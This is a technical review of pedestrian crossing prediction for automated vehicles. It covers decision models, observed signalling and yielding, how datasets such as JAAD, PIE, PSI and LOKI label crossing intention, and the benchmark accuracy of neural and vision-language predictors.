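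An accumulation model can explain why people take longer to decide when a gap is marginal, and why the same person may accept a gap once and refuse it the next time. When the evidence is weak, the total climbs slowly, and noise may push it over the boundary or hold it back until the chance to cross has gone. A fixed threshold on the time to arrival explains neither, because everyone would step out as soon as the gap was long enough.

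In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (2023), Markkula and colleagues tested more elaborate models against 7,200 trials in a pedestrian simulator. The 60 participants decided whether and when to cross between approaching cars. When a car yielded, they tended to cross either early, while it was still far off, or late, when it had almost stopped. Of the models compared, only those that combined evidence accumulation with Bayesian perception reproduced both the early and the late crossings. In Bayesian perception, a person weighs uncertain observations against what they already expect.

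The case for accumulation over thresholds is weaker for pedestrians than for drivers. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five of these favoured accumulation and one found a partial improvement, but all six concerned braking, car following or steering. The seventh, by Tian and colleagues (2025), was the only one about pedestrians, and it favoured a threshold model. It was a hard test for accumulation because Tian's team reused an earlier accumulation model without refitting it to the new data. Bontje and colleagues disclose that their review shares at least one author with 23 of the 28 publications.

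Most of these studies, including Pekkanen's, fit one set of parameters to everybody's data, so some of the spread in crossing times could come from differences between people, each with a fairly steady threshold. An ADS watching a pedestrian for a few seconds may not be able to tell whether she is hesitating because her evidence is growing slowly or because her threshold is high, but the distinction matters for how it updates its forecast. If she has waited two seconds, she may be about to go in the first case, but in the second she will probably stay until the situation changes.

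Drivers who turn across traffic face a similar choice. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov and colleagues modelled left turns in front of an oncoming car, with a boundary (the amount of evidence a driver needs to decide) that falls as the gap closes. The model accounted for both drivers' choices and their response times, and it predicted behaviour in conditions left out of the fitting. A fixed boundary could match the choices but not the response times. However, Bontje and colleagues reported that a falling boundary brought no improvement in later experiments on left turns and overtaking, so its value seems to depend on the task.

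### Looking and gesturing

Researchers call changes in speed and position implicit signals, because road users make them in order to move and others draw conclusions from them. Explicit signals, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or a honk, serve only to communicate. Field observations indicate that explicit signals do not settle many encounters, although safety campaigns often tell pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers.

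*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 701 observed encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. None of the sites had traffic lights for the crossing, and nearly all the roads had a speed limit of 50 km/h. No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their lights. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, as did about 4% of the drivers whose hands the observers could see.

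Of the pedestrians observed, 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. The observers could not reliably tell whether eyes had met, and they dropped eye contact from their observation list after a pilot study. Of the 144 pedestrians questioned afterwards, 27% said they had used eye contact to signal that they meant to cross. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

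A pedestrian's look towards a vehicle is therefore weak evidence for predicting what the pedestrian will do. At the Leeds site, 88% of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle and the vehicle passed the pedestrian in 76% of encounters, so most people who looked probably let it go first. Across the sites, 56% to 99% of pedestrians slowed or stopped before crossing, though all of them had seemed to the observers to be about to cross. Because the team chose only such people, its figures cannot show how often people who don't plan to cross also look at traffic or slow near a kerb.

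Explicit signals may matter more when vehicles are slow or when two people have both stopped and neither will go. Consistent with this, a literature summary in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reports that pedestrians first judge a vehicle's speed, distance and driving style, then use eye contact or gestures to confirm their judgment, especially when the situation is unclear.

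### When drivers yield

At five of the six sites that Lee and colleagues observed, drivers had priority. The sixth was a zebra crossing in Munich. The share of vehicles that slowed or stopped for the observed pedestrian varied widely:

| Site | Encounters | Slowed for the pedestrian | Stopped for the pedestrian | Kept their speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, junction | 200 | 30% | 7% | 22% |
| Athens, junction | 211 | 17% | 9% | 50% |
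| Munich, junction | 107 | 21% | 21% | 38% |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | 11% | 10% | 49% |
| Munich, no crossing point | 25 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | 73% | 55% | 15% |

Where drivers had priority, about 20% slowed and 10% stopped. Both rates were several times higher at the zebra crossing. The comparison within Munich suggests that the priority rule accounts for much of the difference, although the sites also differed in traffic and layout. But drivers do not always yield when the law requires it. Lee and colleagues cite observations by Sucha and colleagues in the Czech city of Olomouc, where 36% of drivers failed to yield at zebra crossings when someone was waiting to cross.

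Pedestrians also have to work out why a vehicle is slowing. In Leeds, 58% of vehicles slowed for other traffic, about twice as many as slowed for the pedestrian, so someone who took every slowing car as an invitation to cross would often be wrong. 18% of drivers there accelerated, which pedestrians may take as a sign that the driver intends to go first.

How much time a driver has probably also affects who goes first. A study by Liu and colleagues (2024), included in Bontje's review, found that drivers approaching a yellow light are more inclined to stop the more time they have before reaching the stop line. Drivers who see a pedestrian late may likewise keep going because stopping would require hard braking. Pedestrians can influence the outcome by stepping forward, and game-theoretic models treat pedestrians and drivers as making strategic choices that affect each other.

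### Do people treat automated vehicles differently?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from real or simulated encounters with human drivers. If people respond differently to automated vehicles, a predictor trained on ordinary traffic will be used in conditions that differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift.

Results so far conflict on whether pedestrians are more cautious in front of automated vehicles, as two studies listed in *Wait or cross?* (2026) show. Dommes and colleagues (2021) put 30 younger and 30 older people in a virtual street in Versailles and found that they hesitated in front of automated vehicles, setting off later and taking longer to cross. In an Australian online survey of 493 people, respondents said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver, and reported more trust and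 less sense of risk.

The French experiment measured movement, so it is stronger evidence of behaviour, though nobody in it could be hurt. When an automated vehicle gave way in the near lane while conventional cars approached in the far lane, participants tended to accept shorter gaps. A vehicle that yields may therefore lead a pedestrian to step into the path of another car, so its planner has to account for that car too.

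Researchers have also tested people's reactions on real streets with a "ghost driver", a person hidden inside a car so that it looks driverless. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch report in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that pedestrians in early trials largely relied on the same movement cues as in ordinary traffic. But people may change their habits as they gain experience. If they learn that automated vehicles nearly always stop, they have less reason to wait for them. Some people already harass or obstruct these vehicles on purpose.

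Studies of actual driverless traffic could settle more of this, but there are few of them. Of the 563 publications on external displays that Tran and colleagues analysed in detail, only ten examined real deployments or on-road tests. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) uses recordings of real encounters to study how people already on the crossing change speed as an automated vehicle approaches. Models of the decision to step out do not cover that phase, although a forecast can be just as wrong when a person stops halfway as when someone sets off unexpectedly.

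### Displays on the outside of the vehicle

An external display is a light, screen, projection or sound that an automated vehicle uses to signal what it is doing to others. Supporters argue that it can replace a driver's eye contact, correct misreadings of the vehicle's movement and show that the vehicle is driving itself. Critics reply that pedestrians already decide mainly by how the vehicle moves, that another signal competes for their attention, and that they may rely on it too much.

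Displays seem to make people more willing to cross. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) surveyed 153 people, of whom 41% said they would wait for a vehicle without a display to stop before they crossed in front of it, compared with 30% for a vehicle with one. The respondents were only imagining the crossings, and the drop is a benefit only if the vehicle is actually yielding to the person who reads the signal. In Pekkanen and colleagues' model, the display adds a fixed amount to the evidence for crossing, whatever the vehicle's speed and distance, so it could lead someone to cross in front of a car that is not slowing enough.

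Tran and colleagues note that virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits from the signals, while tests with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give more mixed results. People may also misunderstand the signals. In an earlier study that Lee and colleagues describe, participants rated the same pulsing light and fast sound as the best way to convey both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

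Reviewers broadly agree that a display should describe the vehicle's state or intention and should not tell a pedestrian to walk. An instruction meant for one person may reach several, and crossing may be safe for only one of them. It is still unclear whether a display adds enough to early, clear braking to justify its risks.

Companies differ in how their driverless cars signal to people outside. Waymo first used the dome on its cars' roofs to help riders find their car, and by 2023 had added symbols that warn of people crossing the road or getting in and out of the car. Zoox relies on coloured lights and ordinary indicators, while Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the vehicle's movement. A pedestrian in San Francisco, where Waymo and Zoox both carry passengers, therefore sees two different sets of signals.

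## What counts as an intention to cross, and how datasets label it

A crossing predictor learns from recorded examples, each labelled with the correct answer. The video shows whether a pedestrian crossed, but not what she intended. To find out, researchers would have to interview her on the street and watch what she did after the car had passed, which Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *PIE*, considered infeasible.

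### Substitutes for a state of mind

Researchers therefore label a substitute for intention. Many label pedestrians by what they did next, so only those who crossed count as having intended to. This label is objective, but it is wrong for people who wanted to cross and had to wait. Other researchers show the video to observers and ask them what the pedestrian wants. Observers can distinguish what a pedestrian wants from what happens, but nobody can check whether they are right.

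Labellers don't have to guess people's intentions in staged recordings, because the researcher decides beforehand what each person will do. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) describes a dataset from the German carmaker Daimler, with 58 sequences of four people following instructions on streets without signals or zebra crossings. The labels are reliable, but a person told to stop at the kerb isn't deciding whether to cross and may not hesitate as a real pedestrian would.

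Asking pedestrians afterwards has a different weakness, because their answers may not show when they formed an intention or whether they changed their minds. Someone who has just let a car pass may say she never meant to go first, even if she did at first.

Whether a pedestrian intends to cross depends on what "intention" means. *PSI* (Jing, Chen et al., 2021) distinguishes future-directed intentions, which are plans, from present-directed intentions, which lead directly to action. A woman walking to a shop across the road plans to cross the whole time, but her intention to go now, in front of this car, may come and go within a few seconds.

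### JAAD: short clips of people near the kerb

Iuliia Kotseruba, Amir Rasouli and John Tsotsos of York University in Toronto created JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), a set of 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds from about 240 hours of driving. Their first description of it, *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016), lists 287 clips from Kremenchuk in Ukraine, 55 from North York in Ontario, and 15 from Hamburg, New York and Lviv combined. Those numbers add up to 357, not the 346 clips in the set, so at least one is wrong, but roughly four in five clips come from Kremenchuk.

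Annotators used event-logging software to mark when a pedestrian stood, walked, looked at traffic, slowed down or gestured, and when the driver slowed or sped up. They labelled the behaviour only of pedestrians who seemed to intend to cross or were close to the kerb. In *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos count 495 such people who crossed and 191 who didn't. Another 2,100 bystanders have boxes marking their positions but no behaviour labels.

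Researchers disagree about whether JAAD labels intention at all. Its annotation guide, *JAAD behavior*, gives a pedestrian the code 1 for completing a crossing, 0 for not crossing and −1 for having no intention of crossing, for example while talking to someone at the kerb. The first two codes describe an outcome, but the last is an annotator's opinion. JAAD also has a yes-or-no intention label. According to Rasouli and Kotseruba's *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024), this label marks bystanders as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to. Both researchers helped create JAAD, but they refuse to use the label in their experiments because it is biased and nobody validated it. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021), by contrast, describes JAAD as annotated with crossing intent and uses the labels to split "standing"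 and "walking" into seven states, such as "waiting" and "going towards" the crossing point.

Some errors are clerical. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, found a standing person who had one identifier in JAAD's annotation file and a different one in its appearance file.

### PIE: the average of 15 opinions

The same group recorded PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) in downtown Toronto, in daylight and in sunny or overcast weather. It has over six hours of continuous video, along with the car's speed from an on-board sensor. It covers 1,842 pedestrians close enough to the road to interact with the driver. The average pedestrian is in view for about 13 seconds, compared with less than 5 in JAAD.

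For each pedestrian, the team cut a clip of about 3 seconds that ended 1.5 to 3 seconds before the crossing or the encounter with the car. The first and last frames were frozen for 4 seconds, with a red arrow over the pedestrian. Observers answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people watched all 1,842 clips in a laboratory, and online workers in Canada and the United States gave ten more answers per clip.

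If *m* is the mean of the 15 answers, the intention score is

*s* = (*m* − 1) / 4

which runs from 0 to 1. For their own model, Rasouli and colleagues rounded the score to 0 or 1. Suppose eight observers answer 5 and seven answer 1. The mean is 3.13 and the score 0.53, which rounds to 1, the same label that a unanimous yes would produce. The later study by Rasouli and Kotseruba instead divides the scale into three equal parts, and 220 of 1,834 pedestrians, or 12%, fall into the unsure middle part.

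York University's page for the *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* lists 519 people who intended to cross and did, 894 who intended to but didn't, and 429 who didn't intend to. Crossing here means crossing in front of the recording car. Of the people observers thought wanted to cross, 63% did not cross in front of the car, and a label based on the outcome would count all of them as not intending to cross.

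Rasouli and colleagues found only two people who crossed even though observers had judged that they didn't want to. The opposite error can't be counted, because the 894 people who were judged to want to cross but didn't may include both people who waited for the car and people whom the observers misread.

### PSI and LOKI: changing judgements and future positions

PIE applies one judgement at one moment to the pedestrian's whole track. Jing and colleagues designed PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent) to capture changes in a pedestrian's intention. They also define that intention more narrowly, as intending to cross the ego vehicle's path at a particular place before the vehicle gets there.

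Their 196 clips, each 15 seconds long, come from a study in which 110 drivers recorded a year of ordinary driving. All show a potential conflict, meaning at some moment the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction. Between 9 and 24 licensed drivers, from a pool of 74 aged 19 to 77, labelled each clip. They chose "cross", "not sure" or "not cross" for every frame, and whenever they changed their answer they explained why, with prompts about the pedestrian, other road users, the road, the person's goal and social norms. Jing and colleagues report an average of 1.2 segments per annotator and encounter, so most annotators seem to have kept one answer throughout.

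Honda researchers built LOKI (Long Term and Key Intentions) from 644 scenes in central Tokyo, which average 12.6 seconds and cover about 28,000 road users, including vehicles. Annotators labeled each road user's action five times a second. The intention label is the action 0.8 seconds later, so a moving car that will have stopped by then is labeled as intending to stop. In *LOKI*, Girase, Gang and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from a goal, which is the position at the end of the forecast, 5 seconds ahead in their experiments. Annotators also marked a potential destination for pedestrians, which is closer to the everyday meaning of intention.

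JAAD and PIE were still the most popular datasets for predicting crossing intention in August 2025, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025). Newer work mostly extends what they cover. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds reasons to PIE's labels, such as two people talking at the roadside, and *IDD-PeD* (2025) provides data on pedestrians in unstructured traffic.

### One clip under each definition

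A hypothetical clip, filmed from a car driving at a steady 30 km/h, begins with a woman standing at the kerb. At 4 seconds she steps into the road. At 5 seconds she steps back because the car hasn't slowed. At 7 seconds the car passes her and she goes out of view. Two seconds later she crosses behind the car.

| Definition | Likely label | What a model trained on it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (JAAD, PIE) | Does not cross | People like her stay back from a car that keeps its speed |
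| Observers' average (PIE) | Wants to cross, throughout | Who has a reason to be on the other side, whatever they do next |
| Frame-by-frame judgement (PSI) | Not sure, then cross from about 4 s, then not cross from about 5 s | How ready she is to go in front of this car |
| Action 0.8 s later (LOKI) | Waiting; stepping out from 3.2 s; retreating from 4.2 s | Her next movement, less than a second ahead |
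| Position at the end of the forecast (LOKI) | The near kerb | Where she will be standing, with no sign that she wants to cross |
| Instruction | Step out and retreat | What a staged retreat looks like |
| Her own report | Wanted to cross, but the car was too close | Much the same as PIE's score, if she remembers accurately |

A planner that treated one of these labels as another could make a serious error, even though none of them is simply wrong. If it treated "does not cross" as "does not want to cross", it might predict that the pedestrian would stay on the kerb even after the car had slowed down for her.

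Clips like this one, in which the pedestrian hesitates to cross, are also extremely rare, according to *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), an analysis of behaviour in JAAD.

### Hindsight and the moment when crossing begins

An annotator who has seen the woman retreat may conclude that she never intended to cross. PIE's observers could not make this mistake, because their clips stopped before the outcome. But their answer could still depend on where the clip stopped. If it ends at 4.5 seconds, which is 2.5 seconds before the car reaches her, the observers see her step into the road, but if it ends half a second earlier, they only see her standing at the kerb.

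PSI's annotators based each answer on the preceding frames, but they went through every video twice, once for the pedestrian's intention and once for the driver's decisions, so on the second pass they already knew how it ended. Hindsight is a greater risk in the reasons added to PIE, because annotators were given the intention and then selected reasons for it, and people can usually find a plausible reason for an answer they already know.

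The outcome label also has to be tied to a moment in the video. In their benchmark, Kotseruba and colleagues define this event as the start of the crossing or, if the person doesn't cross, the last frame in which she is visible. The model is given about half a second of video ending 1 to 2 seconds before the event. For the woman in the example, the event is at 7 seconds, so the model's clips all come from between 4.5 and 6 seconds, which includes her retreat but not her first step. If an annotator had counted that step as the start of a crossing, the event would have been at 4 seconds, and the clips would have shown her only standing at the kerb and been labelled "crosses".

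Earlier studies made this choice differently, even with the same dataset. Of 14 models that Kotseruba and colleagues list, about half used only frames from before the event. The others also used later frames, in which some pedestrians were already crossing. Recognising a crossing in progress is much easier than predicting one, so including those frames raises a model's score without showing that it can anticipate a crossing.

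### How far observers agree

Rasouli and colleagues measured agreement in PIE with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when observers differ only in ways that reflect differences between the pedestrians. It was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. These values describe averages over five and ten observers, and averaging removes much of the individual disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the corresponding value for a single observer, where *R* is the reliability of the average and *k* the number of observers:

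*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

The reliability of a single observer's answer is 0.97 / (5 − 4 × 0.97), or about 0.87, for the laboratory group and 0.93 / (10 − 9 × 0.93), or about 0.57, for the online group. One online worker's answer is a rather noisy label, but the average of ten is dependable. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.90. Observers had most trouble with people who were near the kerb or already in the road but distracted by a phone or a companion, and with people near bus stops.

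PSI's annotators often disagreed about particular moments. Jing and colleagues define disagreement as the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer. Averaged over the whole encounter, it was below 20% in more than 58% of cases. But in more than 30% of cases it exceeded 50% at some point, so no answer had a majority. PSI's narrower question is probably harder to answer, since it concerns what the pedestrian will do in front of this particular car. PSI also contains only encounters with a potential conflict. Jing's team publishes all the individual answers, so a developer can train a model to make less confident predictions where annotators disagreed.

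High agreement does not prove that the observers are right. If most people assume that anyone standing at a traffic light intends to cross, they will wrongly agree that a man waiting there for a friend intends to cross.

### Who gets into the dataset

In JAAD, 72% of the pedestrians with behaviour labels crossed. Adding the bystanders lowers the share to 18%, but bystanders also tend to be farther away. According to *Are They Going to Cross?*, people with behaviour labels were on average 6 to 20 metres from the car and bystanders 20 to 45 metres. A model can therefore get many bystanders right by learning that small, distant figures don't cross. When Kotseruba and colleagues included the bystanders, accuracy rose, but the share of crossing examples that all three models they compared got wrong increased from 3% to 10%.

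The mix of people also affects what a probability means. If crossers and non-crossers look the same in the dataset and on the street, and only their proportions differ, the correction is

odds on the street = predicted odds × (prior odds on the street / prior odds in the dataset)

In JAAD's labelled group, the prior odds of crossing are 495 to 191, or 2.6. Suppose that on an ordinary street only 1% of people near the kerb step out, which is odds of about 0.01. If a model trained on the labelled group without adjustment predicts a crossing with 90% probability, or odds of 9, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.01 / 2.6, or about 0.035, which is a probability of 3.4%. That may still justify slowing down, but a planner that acted on the 90% figure would brake hard for many people who were not going to cross.

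### Waiting that depends on the car

Whether someone crosses in front of a car depends partly on the car. Rasouli and Kotseruba publish counts for PIE's test set that make it possible to compare observers' judgements with outcomes at different speeds of the recording car. The percentages below come from those counts:

| Car's speed (km/h) | Samples judged as wanting to cross | Samples followed by a crossing in front of the car |
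|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 88% | 79% |
| 0–5 | 74% | 47% |
| 5–10 | 74% | 28% |
| 10–20 | 66% | 10% |
| 20–30 | 73% | 7% |
| Over 30 | 74% | 4% |

The judged wish to cross hardly varies once the car is moving, while the share of crossings falls from nearly half to 4%. The car's motion affects whether people cross, but drivers also stop because someone is about to cross, and many of the stationary cars were at red lights. The two columns also use different stretches of video, and one person can supply several samples. Even so, a model trained on outcomes clearly learns about both the pedestrian and the driver.

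The same contrast appears at traffic lights. Observers judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross in 88% of samples when the car had a red light and 89% when it had green or yellow, but the pedestrian then crossed in 68% and 15% respectively. Where there was no light, observers judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross in only 37% of samples. Rasouli and Kotseruba argue that intention, unlike action, does not depend on the surroundings. The similar intention figures for red and for green or yellow fit that view, but the lower figure for places without lights suggests that observers' estimates of intention do depend on the surroundings, perhaps because a person at a signalled crossing looks as if she is there to cross.

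### Predicting the action alone, or the intention as well

A developer has good reasons to predict only the action. The planner needs to know whether someone will enter the vehicle's path, and this can be labelled cheaply by checking later frames of the video. Intention labels require many paid observers and still only record their opinions. Intention alone is also a poor guide to braking. A vehicle that stopped for everyone in PIE who seemed to want to cross would stop for 77% of the labelled pedestrians, and most of that 77% did not cross in front of the recording car.

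The argument for keeping intention separate is that a planner has to compare its own possible actions. The probability that someone crosses in front of the vehicle is roughly

P(cross | *a*) = P(wants to cross) × P(goes | wants to cross, *a*)

where *a* is what the vehicle does. If the woman at the kerb wants to cross, slowing down will probably bring her into the road. If she is waiting for a friend, it will not. A single crossing probability learned from recordings does not distinguish these cases, unless the model also takes the vehicle's planned action as an input and has seen enough examples of each. An early estimate of intention can also tell the system which people to watch before they move.

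Estimating intention has so far brought a modest measured benefit. In the PIE study, it reduced the error of path forecasts by about 4%, less than adding the car's predicted speed did. When Rasouli and Kotseruba trained one model to predict both intention and action, it got only the intention right in 11% of samples and only the action right in 23%, so the two tasks are not identical. PSI's definition is closer to what a planner needs in the next second or two, but it depends on what the vehicle does because it refers to crossing before the vehicle arrives. PIE's definition is easier to separate from the vehicle's behavior, but the planner then needs a second model to predict when people who want to cross will actually go.

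## How crossing predictors work and how accurate they are

A crossing predictor takes a short recording of one pedestrian and outputs the probability that she will start to cross. Many published predictors are tested under the conditions that Kotseruba and colleagues set out in a 2021 benchmark. They also proposed a model, PCPA (pedestrian crossing prediction with attention), which researchers still often use for comparison.

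### From half a second of video to a probability

PCPA receives 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds of video. Each frame supplies four inputs:

- the bounding box around the pedestrian, as four numbers that fix two opposite corners
- her body pose, as the image positions of 18 joints, which a separate program estimates
- the ego vehicle's speed
- the local context, an image 1.5 times the size of the box, which shows her and a little of her surroundings

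Three recurrent networks process the boxes, poses and speeds. Each reads its input one frame at a time and updates a running summary of 256 numbers. The images go to a 3D convolutional network, whose filters span several frames and so respond to movement as well as shape. Attention layers then weight each frame and each of the four inputs, and a final layer turns the result into a number *p* between 0 and 1. With both kinds of attention, accuracy on the PIE dataset rose from 83% to 87%.

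Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, the cross-entropy:

*L* = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *y* is 1 if the person crossed and 0 if she didn't. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. If she crossed, the loss is 0.7 for an output of 0.5 and 4.6 for an output of 0.01.

The observation ends 1 to 2 seconds before the event, so *p* is the probability that the pedestrian will start to cross about 1 to 2 seconds later. For the woman at the kerb in the opening example, one second's notice reduced the braking needed from 3.4 to 2.1 m/s². But every test clip is cut to end shortly before either a first step or the pedestrian's last appearance on camera. In traffic, neither time is known in advance, so a vehicle has to run the predictor continuously, including at moments unlike any in the test.

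### Scores in 2021

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses than to a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

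Kotseruba and colleagues reported these results on PIE:

| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static (VGG16) | One image | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| C3D | Video only | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| I3D | Optical flow (movement between frames) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| MultiRNN | Images, boxes, pose, speed | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| PCPA | Images, boxes, pose, speed | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

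Only 28% of the pedestrians in PIE crossed, so a program that always predicted "not crossing" would be right about 72% of the time. The single-image model was no more accurate. PCPA's AUC was 0.50 on the part of JAAD with behaviour labels, where it had only 324 pedestrians to train on and no speed input.

Accuracy on PIE fell by up to 20% as the time to the event grew from 1 to 2 seconds. It also dropped sharply for pedestrians less than 80 pixels tall. Some models were almost perfect on people more than 500 pixels tall, but in those cases the car was usually stationary or moving very slowly, so a mistake would have mattered least.

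### Results in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 François Landry and Moulay Akhloufi published TrajFusionNet+, a successor to *TrajFusionNet*. It follows the 2021 protocol, observing 16 frames and predicting crossings 1 to 2 seconds ahead, so its scores can be compared with PCPA's. A transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, first forecasts the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the ego vehicle's speed for the next two seconds. Other parts of the model process images with the observed and forecast boxes drawn on them, and a graph that links the pedestrian to nearby people, vehicles, road and pavement. On PIE, the model's accuracy was 0.93, its AUC 0.91 and its F1 0.87. On the whole of JAAD, its F1 was 0.73.

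*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same observation length and horizon. Its model adds estimated depth maps to the inputs and reaches 0.92 accuracy and 0.90 AUC on PIE.

These are real gains over 2021, but most of them are several years old. In Landry and Akhloufi's comparison, PedFormer, a model from 2023, has the same accuracy and F1 on PIE as their own model. Small differences between recent models also mean little, because PIE's test set has 719 pedestrians, so an accuracy of 0.93 has a margin of error of about 0.02 either way. Even the figures for a single model vary between papers. PCPA's AUC on PIE is 0.86 in the 2021 benchmark and 0.91 in Landry and Akhloufi's table.

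Vision-language models are harder to compare with other predictors because the tests differ. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, gave four such models 16 frames and asked about the next 16, which cover about half a second. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4V, scored 0.81 for accuracy and 0.73 for F1 on PIE. Azarmi and colleagues say that the larger vision-language models consistently outperform conventional ones, but in their own table a conventional model, PIP-Net, scored higher on PIE, with 0.91 and 0.84. GPT-4V was about level with PIP-Net on another dataset, FU-PIP. GPT-4V is several years old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

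*VLM-VPI* (2026) reports 92.3% accuracy for a system that combines visual observations with reasoning by a language model, GPT-OSS 20B. The system missed 5.9% of crossings when its prompt included real-world examples and 10.2% without them. In the same accuracy comparison, an older model, CAPformer, scored 82.4%, but other papers report 88% for it on PIE, so the test conditions evidently differed. The results therefore do not show that the system matches TrajFusionNet+.

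Large models can be useful without running in the vehicle. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers also use them to label data and train smaller models. Speed is a constraint even for specialised predictors. On a consumer graphics card, TrajFusionNet+ takes 197 milliseconds to make a prediction, including preparing its inputs but not detection and tracking. A car at 25 mph travels 2.2 metres in that time.

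### What each input contributes

One way to measure an input's contribution is to remove it and retrain the model, a test called an ablation. Another is to leave the trained model alone and shuffle that input among the test clips, so that a pedestrian's pose, for instance, comes from someone else. Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, did this with five models on PIE, shuffling among clips from similar situations. The average losses of accuracy were:

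| Shuffled input | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bounding box | 9.1 |
| Ego vehicle's speed | 5.1 |
| Local context | 4.7 |
| Body pose | 1.3 |

The low value for pose conflicts with several earlier studies that found it important. Pose may still be informative, since a turned torso or a lifted foot can precede a step, but programs that estimate pose often get it wrong for people who are far away or partly hidden. In the 2021 benchmark, the choice of image also made little difference. PCPA scored 0.86 with a tight crop of the pedestrian, 0.87 with the local context and 0.88 with the whole scene.

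A model can predict crossing fairly well using bounding boxes alone. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (2021) describes a transformer that does this with an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.83. These results are apparently on PIE, since the scores the paper lists for rival models are their PIE scores.

A box gives the pedestrian's position in the image and her movement across it, but its size also reveals the car's approach. The height *h* of the box is inversely proportional to her distance *D*. If the car approaches at speed *v*, then

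*h* / (d*h*/d*t*) = *D* / *v* = *τ*

where *τ* is the time to arrival, the same quantity that pedestrians use to judge a gap. Suppose her box is 100 pixels tall at 30 metres. Half a second later, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 25 metres away and the box is 120 pixels tall. If the car had been stationary, the box would still be 100 pixels tall. A model that uses only boxes can therefore still infer how the car is moving.

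### What the recorded driver gives away

The PIE and JAAD datasets come from cars driven by people, who reacted to the pedestrians in front of them. If a driver has already begun to brake for someone who is about to cross, a model can predict the crossing from the car's falling speed. It can therefore score well by learning when drivers expect a crossing, without learning much about pedestrians.

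Drivers often slow before a pedestrian starts to cross. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) examined 284 recorded approaches. In 34% of them, the driver slowed enough for the vehicle's time to arrival to increase before the pedestrian stepped into its path.

Azarmi and colleagues trained a model on the car's speed alone, with no information about the pedestrian. It reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74 on PIE, close to PCPA's 0.86 and 0.77 in the 2021 benchmark. The comparison is loose because Azarmi and colleagues' models predicted only half a second ahead. In clips where pedestrians crossed in front of a slowing car, they then replaced the car's speeds with those from a clip where the car had not slowed, and AUC fell by 12.8 points. In clips where pedestrians didn't cross, they substituted the speeds of a slowing car, and AUC fell by 7.8 points.

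Removing speed from TrajFusionNet+ lowered its F1 on PIE from 0.87 to 0.81. Precision hardly changed, but recall fell from 0.88 to 0.76, so the model missed twice as many crossings. The effect on JAAD was small, perhaps because JAAD records speed only in words such as "moving slow".

Part of speed's contribution is legitimate, because people are less likely to step out in front of a fast car. As with the PIE counts by speed, recordings alone cannot separate this effect from the driver's reaction. Swapping speeds cannot separate them either, because it changes only the model's input, not the pedestrian's behaviour.

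The distinction matters once an ADS is driving, because its speed then depends partly on the prediction. Suppose a predictor has learned that people cross in front of cars that brake. With no attentive human to brake first, the predicted probability of a crossing stays low while the vehicle holds its speed, so the planner has no reason to brake. TrajFusionNet+ relies on vehicle speed more than most models do, since it also forecasts the recorded driver's future speed and uses that forecast as evidence.

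A warning would be most valuable when the driver does not slow down, but in two small samples of such crossings, every model missed more than half. Azarmi and colleagues found 17 clips in which a pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating. PCPA, the best of the five models, predicted 7 of these crossings, and the others predicted between 2 and 5. Of 28 pedestrians who crossed while the car had a green light, typically as it turned into the street they were crossing, the best model predicted 46%.

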